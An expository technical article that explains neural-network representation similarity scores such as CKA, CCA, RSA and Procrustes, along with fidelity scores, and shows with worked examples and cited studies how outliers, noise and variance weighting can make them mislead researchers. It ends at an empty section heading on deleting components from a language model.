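# When similarity and fidelity scores for model representations mislead researchers

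## What similarity and fidelity scores measure

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a value, its activation, for every input. One layer of a language model can have thousands of units, so researchers who study what happens between input and output often summarize a comparison as a single number. A similarity score measures how alike two sets of activations are. A fidelity score measures how well an explanation of a network, or a simplified stand-in for part of it, matches its target, which is the activation, computation or output it should reproduce.

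Both kinds of score serve as evidence in AI alignment, the work on whether AI systems do what people intend. Much of that work alters a finished model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), and researchers then want to know where in the network the change happened. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) addressed a question of this type, how a network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. It compared activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which has since become one of the most widely used similarity scores. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) lists other conclusions that rest on CKA, including claims about transfer learning and about how vision transformers differ from older image networks.

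Fidelity scores mostly serve to judge interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active units drawn from a large dictionary, and a circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers credit with a given task. An auditor who searches a model for signs of deception with such a tool is looking at the tool's version of the model, and the fidelity score is the main reason to think that the version resembles the original. (Papers on similarity also use the word "alignment" for agreement between two networks' activations. That sense has no connection with safety.)

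### Why two networks share no coordinates

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than thirty scores, defines a representation as a matrix $X$ of the activations in one layer of a network. The matrix has one row for each of the $n$ inputs given to the network and one column for each of the layer's $p$ units.

The rows of two such matrices correspond, because row 1 belongs to the same picture in both, but the columns do not. A unit's position in a layer carries no meaning, since anyone can reorder the units, reorder the weights of the next layer to match, and get a network with exactly the same outputs. Two networks may also differ in width. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) states that with no shared coordinate system there is nothing to correlate. Most similarity scores get around this by using the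 rows to record how the inputs lie relative to one another inside each network, then comparing the two arrangements.

### CKA on three pictures

Take two invented networks with two units each, and three pictures.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4, 2 | 0, 5 |
| dog | 4, 0 | 3, 6 |
| truck | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

CKA first centers the data by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. Network A then has (1, 1) for the cat, (1, −1) for the dog and (−2, 0) for the truck. Network B has (−2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), in the same order. The input farthest from the other two is the truck in A and the cat in B.

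Next come the inner products among inputs. For each pair of pictures, multiply the activations unit by unit and add up. In network A the cat and the dog give 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and the cat and the truck give 1·(−2) + 1·0 = −2. All pairs together fill a three-by-three matrix for each network:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

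Both matrices now have the pictures as rows and columns, so they can be compared even if one network has two units and the other two thousand.

The last step treats each matrix as one long list of nine numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 28. Each list has length $\sqrt{40}$. The score is therefore 28/40 = 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, for centered matrices $X$ and $Y$,

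$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|},$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the linear version. Other versions replace the inner product with a different measure of likeness between inputs, but Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought CKA into the study of neural networks, found that it made little difference in most of their experiments.

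They also rewrote the formula in a way that explains a good deal of its behavior. Break each representation into independent directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, with $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ for the amount of variance along each. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

The score weights each match between two directions by the product of their variances. A direction in which the activations barely vary therefore has almost no effect on the score, however much later layers use it.

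### Invariance, and the argument that produced CKA

A score is invariant to a change in a representation if the change does not affect the score. CKA is invariant to rotating or reflecting the activations and to reordering the units, because these changes preserve every inner product. It is also invariant to multiplying all activations by the same positive number, because this scales $K$ uniformly and the cosine cancels the scaling. Adding a constant shift also leaves the score unchanged, because centering removes it.

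The central question for Kornblith and colleagues was whether a score should tolerate more than this. Earlier work had used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of units in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other. CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map, meaning any mixing and stretching of the units that another linear map can undo. There is a good argument for this invariance. The next layer computes some function of $XW$, where $W$ holds its weights. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product unchanged. The network's behavior therefore stays the same, and on this argument the score should too.

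A similarity score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as inputs and linearly independent rows, where each row represents one input. To prove this, let $X$ and $Y$ be two such representations of the same inputs, with the same number of units. Add further independent rows to both until they become square, invertible matrices $X'$ and $Y'$, and set $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $A$ is invertible and $XA = Y$, so the score must give $X$ and $Y$ the same value when each is compared with any third representation.

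The three pictures show the effect with only two units, which are enough because centering removes one dimension. If network A's centered activations are $(a_1, a_2)$, then $-0.5a_1 - 1.5a_2$ and $0.5a_1 - 0.5a_2$ are exactly network B's activations for all three pictures. CCA would score the two networks as identical, even though a different picture is the odd one out in each.

This matters in practice because some convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) have layers with more units than the training set has examples. Kornblith and colleagues also objected that a score that ignores scale misses something networks have in common. Gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions.

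"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, the layer with the highest score in another copy should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best CCA variant tested.

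That result established CKA's reputation, but the same paper reports a less one-sided result for transformer translation models. With 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs, every score passed the test, and one CCA variant beat linear CKA at three of the four points in a layer where activations could be read. This fits the theorem, which applies only when there are as many units as inputs. When there are far more inputs than units, the only remaining argument against CCA is the one about scale.

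### Three other ways to compare arrangements

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain recordings with computer models. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe its core object as the matrix of distances between the responses to each pair of stimuli. Researchers compute this matrix for both systems and correlate the two, often by rank, so that only the order of the distances matters. The invariances depend on which distance and correlation they choose. With Euclidean distance and rank correlation, RSA has the same invariances as CKA, which are rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shifts. On the three pictures, this version of RSA gives −0.5, whereas CKA gave 0.7.

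Procrustes distance keeps the activations themselves and looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one representation closest to the other:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q} \|XQ - Y\|.$$

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after the best rotation, so 0 means a perfect match. The formula alone is invariant only to rotations and reflections. Researchers usually center both matrices and scale them to length 1 first, which makes the distance invariant to shifts and uniform scaling too, and gives it a range of 0 to about 1.41. Networks A and B are 0.44 apart. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality (the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z), so it suits clustering many models.

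The mutual nearest-neighbor score asks a more local question. For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbors in the two representations, $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$, and take the average share that the lists have in common:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, the dog picture contributes nothing to the agreement between A and B, because its nearest neighbor is the cat in one and the truck in the other. The score stays the same under any change that preserves the neighbor lists, including rotation, uniform scaling, and many distortions of the larger layout. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that agreement on who the neighbors are does not constrain how far away they are.

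Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) popularized this score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which claims that capable models of different kinds converge on similar representations. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They switched because CKA counts every pair of inputs, and the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That choice is defensible, but it means the evidence for convergence depends partly on which notion of similarity one adopts.

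### Fidelity as a share of the possible improvement

A raw fidelity figure is hard to read. If a stand-in for part of a model gets 80% of test questions right, the number could be excellent or poor, depending on how the full model does and how a trivial substitute would do. Many fidelity scores therefore have the form

$$F = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{maximum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

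A score of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 1 means as good as possible. Explained variance, familiar from regression, is one such score. Its baseline is predicting each unit's average and its maximum is perfect reconstruction, so it equals 1 minus the ratio of squared error to variance.

A fidelity score depends on which baseline researchers choose. Suppose the full model gets 90% of answers right and the stand-in gets 80%. If the baseline is random guessing among ten answers, which gets 10% right, fidelity is (80 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.88. If the baseline is a crude rule of thumb that gets 60% right, the same stand-in's fidelity is (80 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.67.

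Similarity scores can take the same form. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeatedly shuffle the rows of one representation so that its inputs no longer match the other's. They use a high percentile of the resulting scores as the baseline and count anything below it as zero. Khaous and Wisniewski use untrained networks as the baseline instead. In their comparison of speech models with the acoustic layout of vowels, pre-trained models had a median RSA score of 0.90 and untrained ones 0.50, with a ceiling of almost exactly 1. If the untrained score is set to 0 and the ceiling to 1, the pre-trained score becomes 0.80.

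The choice of target matters just as much. A stand-in that reconstructs activations with a small average error can still change the model's answers if the errors are in directions that later layers depend on.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Calling a score misleading requires some idea of what it should have been. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), who benchmark 24 similarity scores in *ReSi*, hold that no general ground truth exists. They use two substitutes: whether models give different predictions, and whether researchers built them to differ, for instance by training some on random labels. For alignment work, the natural standard is function, meaning what the network does with its activations. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues warn that networks that behave alike may still have quite different representations. If two networks behave differently, their representations must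 differ somewhere, unless the final classification layer accounts for the gap.

So a score can change when the network's function does not. If we multiply the second unit of network A by three and divide the weights that read from it by three, every output stays the same, but CKA between the old and new versions of A is 0.6, lower than the 0.7 between A and B. This happens because CKA is deliberately not invariant to all linear maps. Davari and colleagues raised and lowered CKA almost at will without substantially changing what the networks did. Moving a few data points can be enough to change the score.

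A score can also stay the same when function changes. CKA weights directions by variance, so this is likely wherever a task depends on a low-variance direction. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Ding and colleagues removed such directions. Simple classifiers that took the activations as input became much less accurate, while the CKA score hardly changed.

Some scores are high by chance. The 0.7 between A and B is lower than a random pairing of A's three pictures with B's would give on average. Of the six possible pairings, two give 1 and four give 0.7, so the average is 0.8. Three inputs is an extreme case, but Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level of scores like CKA grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. For the mutual nearest-neighbor score, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of width.

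Finally, a score can saturate, meaning it is so close to its maximum that good and bad cases look alike. This can easily happen with the ratio form when the baseline is very poor. If the maximum is 100 points above the baseline, a stand-in that falls 1 point short scores 0.99 and one that falls 3 points short scores 0.97. Both scores look nearly perfect, though the second shortfall is three times the first. "Loss recovered", a common fidelity score for sparse autoencoders, has this problem.

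## Moving a few data points can collapse a CKA score

Tripling one unit of network A lowered CKA to 0.6 without changing any output. CKA can fall much further, even when the activations for most inputs stay exactly the same. Davari and colleagues proved this for a copy of a layer's activations in which the same vector, of length $c$, is added to the activations of some inputs. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches a fixed value, which is often close to zero.

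### The theorem

Center the original activations, and let $r$ be the share of inputs that stay in place, $m$ the average activation vector of those inputs, and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ the variances along the layer's independent directions. Then

$$\lim_{c \to \infty} \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\|m\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}} \cdot \sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

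where $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of an input's activation vector.

The fraction $r/(1-r)$ is 1 when half of the inputs move. The fraction with $m$ compares the squared distance between the unmoved group's center and the center of the data with the squared distance between a typical input and the center of the data. $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the activations use. It is 10 when ten directions have equal variance, and just above 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance.

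The product of the two fractions is the share of the layer's variance that lies between the centers of the moved and unmoved groups, rather than within the groups. After a very large shift, only an input's group still matters in the copy, so CKA depends on how closely the original arrangement already followed that division. The score ends up near zero if the two groups originally overlapped, but stays close to 1 if the division already accounted for 90% of the variance.

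For a case with half the data shifted, take an experiment from the same paper. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a cube with sides of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and another 10,000 from an identical cube whose center lies 1.1 away along one axis. They then moved the second cube. The unmoved cube's center is 0.55 from the center of all the data, so $\|m\|^2$ is 0.3025. The average squared length is 83.6, nearly all of it from the spread inside the cubes, and $D$ is about 987. The limit is

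$$1 \cdot \frac{0.3025}{83.6} \cdot \sqrt{987} \approx 0.11.$$

In the experiment, CKA quickly fell below 0.2, even though the points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another. According to the formula for a finite shift, CKA reaches 0.2 at a distance of about 11, not much more than a typical point's distance of 9 from the center. The Gaussian (RBF) version of CKA, which treats two inputs as less similar the farther apart they are, also fell below 0.2. It avoided this drop only when the researchers made the kernel so narrow that just the closest inputs counted as similar, a setting that Kornblith and colleagues had already found much less informative.

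If only one input out of 10,000 moves, the unmoved share is 0.9999 and $r/(1-r)$ is 9,999. The center of the other inputs is only 1/9,999 as far from the center of all inputs as the moved input originally was. If that input started at a typical distance, the two fractions multiply to 1/9,999. With a participation ratio of 100, the limit is 10/9,999, or about 0.001. Moving a randomly chosen half of the inputs gives the same 0.001 on average, because a random split leaves almost no variance between the two centers.

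The limit does not show how far the input has to travel. Under the same assumptions, and with a shift at right angles to the existing data, the score falls like this:

| Shift, in multiples of an input's typical distance from the center | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 |
| 30 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |

An ordinary outlier among 10,000 inputs barely changes the CKA score. A single input has to be extremely far from the others to ruin it, but a larger group that moves together can do so over a much shorter distance, as the cubes show.

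### Why the network can ignore the shift

Suppose the next layer multiplies an activation vector $x$ by its weights $W$. Write the shift as $c$ times a vector $v$ of length 1. A shifted input then gives

$$(x + cv)W = xW + c\,vW.$$

If $v$ is at right angles to all the weight vectors in $W$, then $vW = 0$, and the next layer receives the same values as before, however large $c$ is. Such directions must exist wherever a wide layer feeds a narrower one. For example, a final layer with ten outputs depends on at most ten directions of a 64-unit layer, so activations can move along at least 54 other directions without affecting any output.

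The same algebra applies to linear classifiers. A linear classifier with weights $w$ assigns an input to a class if $w \cdot x$ exceeds some threshold. Moving one class at right angles to $w$ does not change $w \cdot x$ for any input, so the same boundary still separates the classes with the same margin (the gap between the boundary and the nearest points). Davari and colleagues chose this case deliberately, because learning theory links separable classes and wide margins to good performance on new data. If one classifier separates the classes equally well in two representations, those representations are therefore alike in a way that matters.

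The low score is still defensible, because the geometry has changed. In the shifted copy, a new direction carries most of the variance, and another network could learn to use it. But the low score is not evidence that the network now works differently.

Davari and colleagues repeated the test on a nine-layer network trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output, and it got about 91% of them right. Then they moved the activations of one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved activations dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of one image could also lower the score, but they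 had to be moved much farther.

### Networks retrained to show a chosen map

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network, plot the scores as a grid called a CKA map, and compare architectures by comparing their maps. To test how much a network's map can change while its outputs stay the same, Davari and colleagues retrained their image classifier to reproduce the original network's outputs while also matching a target map they chose. An automatic rule reduced the weight on matching the map whenever accuracy fell by more than a small tolerance, and increased it otherwise.

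Some of the targets were jokes. The researchers used pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, and the retrained networks' maps came to resemble them closely. Accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%, against 85.9% for the original. They also pushed the scores up or down, for two kinds of CKA and for a small vision transformer:

| Change to the map | Original classifier, linear CKA | Original classifier, Gaussian CKA | Vision transformer, linear CKA |
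|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Raise similarity of first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| Raise similarity of all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Lower similarity of all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Raising CKA scores reduced accuracy by at most half a point. Lowering them was harder in the transformer, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points, so the network's behavior changed.

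Two networks can get the same number of images right but disagree about which ones, so similar accuracy can hide a change in behavior. That is less likely here because the training goal penalized any departure from the original outputs, including on images that the network got wrong. The classifiers with linear CKA also averaged 65.5% to 66.0% accuracy on images corrupted with noise, blur or fog that were not used in training, compared with 66.0% for the original.

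Davari and colleagues then plotted the last hidden layer of the network in which they had raised all the scores. A set of points from one class had moved away from the rest in a single direction. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although they had not built it into the optimization procedure.

High CKA scores can mislead even when nobody has moved any data points. The same paper compares a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and one that was untrained. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, but their filters looked quite different, and linear classifiers trained on those layers did not distinguish the images equally well.

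### Block structure in large networks

The joke maps are artificial, but a few extreme inputs had already shaped a well-known finding. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) computed CKA maps for image networks of many sizes. The maps of wide and deep networks contained a large bright square, which the paper called the block structure, where a long run of consecutive layers all scored very high with one another. It appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, and smaller networks also showed it when trained on less data.

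The obvious reading is that these layers all represent the images in much the same way. The formula that splits CKA into directions suggests something narrower. When one direction carries nearly all the variance in both layers, every other term becomes negligible and

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \langle u_1, v_1 \rangle^2,$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the dominant directions of the two layers. Nguyen and colleagues found exactly such a direction in the layers of the block. When they removed it and computed CKA again, the block nearly vanished. The direction also differed from one training run to the next, even between networks with the same design.

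Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the direction to a few images whose values along it were orders of magnitude above the median. In one network, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds. In a second network, which differed only in its random starting point, they had white backgrounds. To test whether color was responsible, the researchers filled an entire image with the color of its top left pixel. These solid-color images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, and the network that responded to blue did not respond strongly to white.

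Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the CKA calculation removed the block in all three training runs examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The networks were the same each time, and only the set of images used to compare their layers changed.

An input that lies far out in only one representation pulls CKA toward 0, while one that lies far out in both pulls it toward 1. For example, if two otherwise unrelated representations of 10,000 inputs both have a participation ratio of 100, placing the same input 100 times farther out than usual in both gives a CKA of about 0.99.

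Background color is a real property of the images, and the layers do pass it along. Nguyen and colleagues do not conclude that the block is noise. Their earlier paper also found that some layers inside a block could be removed with little loss of accuracy, which fits the idea that those layers do redundant work. But networks can perform well without the block. When Nguyen and colleagues penalized layers during training for having more than 20% of their variance in one direction, the block disappeared and accuracy did not suffer. Davari and colleagues got a similar result by retraining wide networks to produce the CKA map of a narrow one. In networks two, four and five times as wide, the block pattern disappeared and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points, rising in one case.

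Nguyen and colleagues studied image networks that were large for their training datasets, and left language models for later work. Some language models have an even more lopsided distribution. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) examined "massive activations" (those greater than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median) in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models like this, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance, so CKA mostly compares those directions. The severity of the problem varies between language models. In Llama-3-8B, activations peaked at 30 to 40, and hundreds of directions were needed to account for the same share of the variance.

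*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure with a simpler score, the cosine between two words' activations averaged over their tokens. In models that read text from left to right, almost any two words scored about 1.000, even random pairs. One token near the start had activations so large that they determined the average, so the researchers had to exclude the first position. CKA's centering prevents this only when every input has the same huge activations.

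### Irrelevant noise

A CKA score can also collapse without an outlier. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted networks that solve a task in a new way. They trained one network normally, then another on the same task with a penalty for similarity to the first. They noticed that CKA would be a poor choice of penalty because the second network could lower the score by filling most of its units with activity unrelated to the task, while keeping the old solution in a few dimensions.

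To see how far this lowers the score, let the shared solution occupy $k$ dimensions, and let there be $P$ inputs. The second network has the same $k$ dimensions plus many units of strong random noise. With enough noise units, the noise makes every input about equally unlike every other, so the matrix of inner products approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. CKA then becomes the cosine between the original matrix $K$ and the identity:

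$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K}{\sqrt{P}\,\|K\|} \le \sqrt{\frac{k}{P}},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,K$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a 10-dimensional solution and 10,000 inputs, the score is at most 0.03, although the second network contains the whole of the first network's solution.

Linear prediction detects the overlap in only one direction. The noisy network's activations predict the clean network's perfectly, but the clean network's activations explain only a share $k/P$ of the variance in the noisy network's, because they contain no information about the noise. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used prediction from the new network to the old one as their penalty.

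This derivation uses an extreme case, with strong noise in many units. The result still matters for anyone who treats a low CKA score as proof that two networks found different solutions, especially if training rewarded the low score.

### How defenders of CKA reply

Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that used it, and that some of the problematic changes may not come up in many applications. They ask for particular care when researchers do not know or control how a model was trained, as with pre-trained models downloaded from the internet. They advise using several scores, including simple ones such as Procrustes distance, and saying which kind of similarity each one measures.

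Other researchers defend CKA by arguing that ordinary changes are mild. *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making a trained network forget part of what it learned, proves that stretching each unit by a factor close to 1 moves CKA only slightly away from 1. This is consistent with the theorem on shifted subsets, which concerns large movements by some of the inputs. The proof is less reassuring for forgetting itself, because forgetting one class of images means changing how the network represents that class while leaving the others alone, which is closer to shifting a subset than to stretching every unit slightly.

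Researchers can also check a conclusion drawn from CKA by repeating the comparison with other scores. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) did this for an earlier claim that image networks have similar representations if they are robust, meaning that they withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. Scores built on other principles agreed with CKA, so the finding was probably not an artifact of using CKA. Agreement among scores is limited evidence, though. In a test on ImageNet, scores that compare the overall arrangement of inputs rated two networks as more similar on images where their predictions differed than on images where their predictions matched.

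A different remedy is to drop exact distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes scores that depend only on the order of distances, such as whether the cat is nearer to the dog than to the truck. Moving 2% of the inputs can change only the comparisons that involve those inputs, so the possible change in the score depends on the share of outliers, however far they move. Replacing CKA with a local score may not solve the problem. Nearest-neighbor scores did badly in the paper's test, with 98% of the inputs identical. When neighbors are the inputs with the largest inner products, one distant point can become a neighbor of many others.

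Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, keep CKA but clean up the representations first. They begin with a case in which the uncleaned score fails completely. Take two uncorrelated features, $f$ and $g$, with equal variance. In one network, $M$ units carry $f$ and one unit carries $g$. In the other, one unit carries $f$ and $M$ units carry $g$. If the next layer divides its weight on a repeated feature equally among the copies, both networks compute the same function. Their CKA is

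$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 1 for a single copy, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

Yamins and Nayebi's canonical CKA keeps one copy of each feature that the next layer's computation needs, scales every feature to the same length, and then compares the matrices of inner products. In the example, it gives 1 for any number of copies. They prove that it equals 1 whenever a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, provided certain conditions hold. The main condition is that a function has only one minimal set of features. They argue that this is usually true, but call it an assumption and list cases where it can fail, including the extra freedom that residual connections and attention can introduce. Transformers use both, so the guarantee is less certain for them.

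This kind of cleaning removes directions the computation does not need, so it would remove a shift that the next layer ignores. It would not remove the blue images, because rescaling a feature multiplies its activation on every image by the same number. An image with an activation a thousand times the median would still have one a thousand times the median. Giving features equal scale only stops one such feature from outweighing all the others.

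Yamins and Nayebi also show that high scores from ordinary CKA are more trustworthy than low ones. A score very near 1 guarantees that the activations nearly coincide after a rotation and uniform scaling, though this closeness is weighted by variance and can miss low-variance directions. Low scores come with no matching guarantee, and they write that "low raw CKA by itself proves little".

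## A near-perfect score can leave out the information a task needs

Even a CKA score very near 1 can miss low-variance directions, so it is weak evidence about any task that depends on them. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) optimized artificial data solely to score as high as possible against recordings from monkeys' brains, then checked whether the data contained the information that mattered in the monkeys' tasks.

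### Turning noise into a high score

The researchers started with a matrix of random numbers, the same shape as the recordings. Scores like CKA are differentiable, so the researchers could calculate whether to increase or decrease each number to raise the score. They repeated these adjustments until the score was close to its maximum. The artificial data did not come from a network trained on any task, so any information it contained about the task could only have come from optimizing the score.

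As the score rose, they trained linear classifiers to decode task variables from the artificial data and tested them on held-out data. They did this for recordings from five earlier experiments:

| Recordings | Brain area | Neurons | What the classifier had to decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mante 2013 | Prefrontal cortex | 727 | Whether the monkey should attend to color or motion |
| Siegel 2015 | Frontal eye field | 1,220 | Whether the monkey should attend to color or motion |
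| Hatsopoulos 2007 | Primary motor cortex | 141 | Which of eight directions the monkey reached in |
| Majaj 2015 | Inferior temporal cortex | 168 | Which of eight categories an object belonged to |
| Freeman 2013 | Early visual cortex | 205 | Whether an image showed a texture or noise |

Artificial data could reach a CKA score near 1 with the Siegel recordings without containing all the task information. Even at that score, classifiers were less accurate on the artificial data than on the real recordings.

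Unregularized linear regression failed on the same recordings. Its score is the share of the recordings' variance that weighted sums of the artificial data's columns can explain. The Siegel matrix had 462 rows (42 conditions at 11 time steps) and, after compression, 278 columns. With that many columns, even pure noise explains about 60% (278/462) of the variance. Penalizing large weights and testing the fit on held-out data reduce this problem. But for some penalty strengths, Cloos and colleagues still found artificial data that scored near 1 but allowed worse decoding than the recordings did.

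They also asked how high a score must be for classifiers to recover 90% of the task information in the recordings. For the Mante recordings, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on which of six similarity measures they used. An angular Procrustes score (Procrustes distance expressed as an angle and rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match) of just over 0.5 could be enough for the Mante recordings, but the Siegel recordings required more than 0.8. Readers therefore learn little from a reported similarity of 0.8 unless they also know how that measure behaves on that dataset.

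In a shorter paper with the same title, Cloos, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared CKA with angular Procrustes on recordings from V4, another visual area. All the task variables were harder to decode from data with a CKA of 0.9 to the recordings than from the recordings themselves, but they were as easy to decode when the angular Procrustes score was 0.9. The comparison somewhat favors angular Procrustes because 0.9 is a stricter target on the angular scale, where it corresponds to a cosine of 0.988. Converting CKA to an angle as well made it more sensitive to small components but did not remove the problem.

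Researchers rarely optimize data just to raise a score, so ordinary models may not fail this badly. But Cloos and colleagues also compared the Mante and Siegel recordings with recurrent networks trained on the monkeys' tasks, and different scores ranked different networks as most similar to the brain. The choice of score also determined whether the networks beat a crude baseline that kept only each neuron's average activity over time, with no information about what the monkey saw or did.

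### Why small components barely count

The cause is the variance weighting in CKA's formula, whose directions $u_i$, with variances $\lambda_i$, are called principal components. Suppose a model reproduces some of a representation's components exactly and leaves out the rest. Each component that the model keeps matches itself perfectly and matches the others not at all, so the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i^2}}.$$

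If two components account for 90% and 10% of the variance and the model captures only the larger one, CKA is $0.9/\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.9/\sqrt{0.82}$, or about 0.994.

Procrustes also has a cosine form, which is the cosine between the two representations after the best rotation. For the same model it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i}} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949.$$

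The only difference is that CKA squares the variances. A component with a ninth of the variance of another has a ninth of the weight in Procrustes, but only 1/81 of the weight in CKA. Here is what happens when a model captures only the largest component:

| Variance of the components | CKA | Cosine form of Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.919 | 0.837 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.994 | 0.949 |
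| 50%, and fifty more with 1% each | 0.990 | 0.707 |

In the last row, the model misses half of the variance and still gets a CKA of 0.99, because the missing half is spread over many small components.

A linear classifier, by contrast, can use a component with little variance by giving it a large weight, as long as the component also has little noise. Suppose the 10% component records whether the monkey should attend to color or motion, and the 90% component has nothing to do with it. A classifier could then be right every time on the original representation but do no better than chance on the model with a CKA of 0.994.

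Cloos and colleagues derived a similar result for replacing a component with noise of equal variance. In the 90/10 case, replacing the smaller component gives a CKA of about 0.988 and a cosine Procrustes of 0.90. Their formulas closely matched the scores measured when they replaced single components in all five sets of recordings. By running the same procedure on random data with the same variances, they could also predict the score at which the artificial data would capture each component of a recording, which shows that this score depended on how the variance was distributed and not on anything specific to brains.

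The same weighting makes CKA very sensitive to the largest component. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data in which the components' sizes fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The largest component has about 61% of the variance but 92% of the squared variance, and deleting it reduced CKA from 1 to 0.273, close to the 0.276 that the formula gives.

Other scores are affected too. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested how often RSA could detect a single dimension of meaning in a set of objects. RSA usually detected high-variance dimensions, which captured broad categories such as food or animals. It detected low-variance dimensions, such as whether something is fluffy or orange, much less often.

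### Deleting components from a language model

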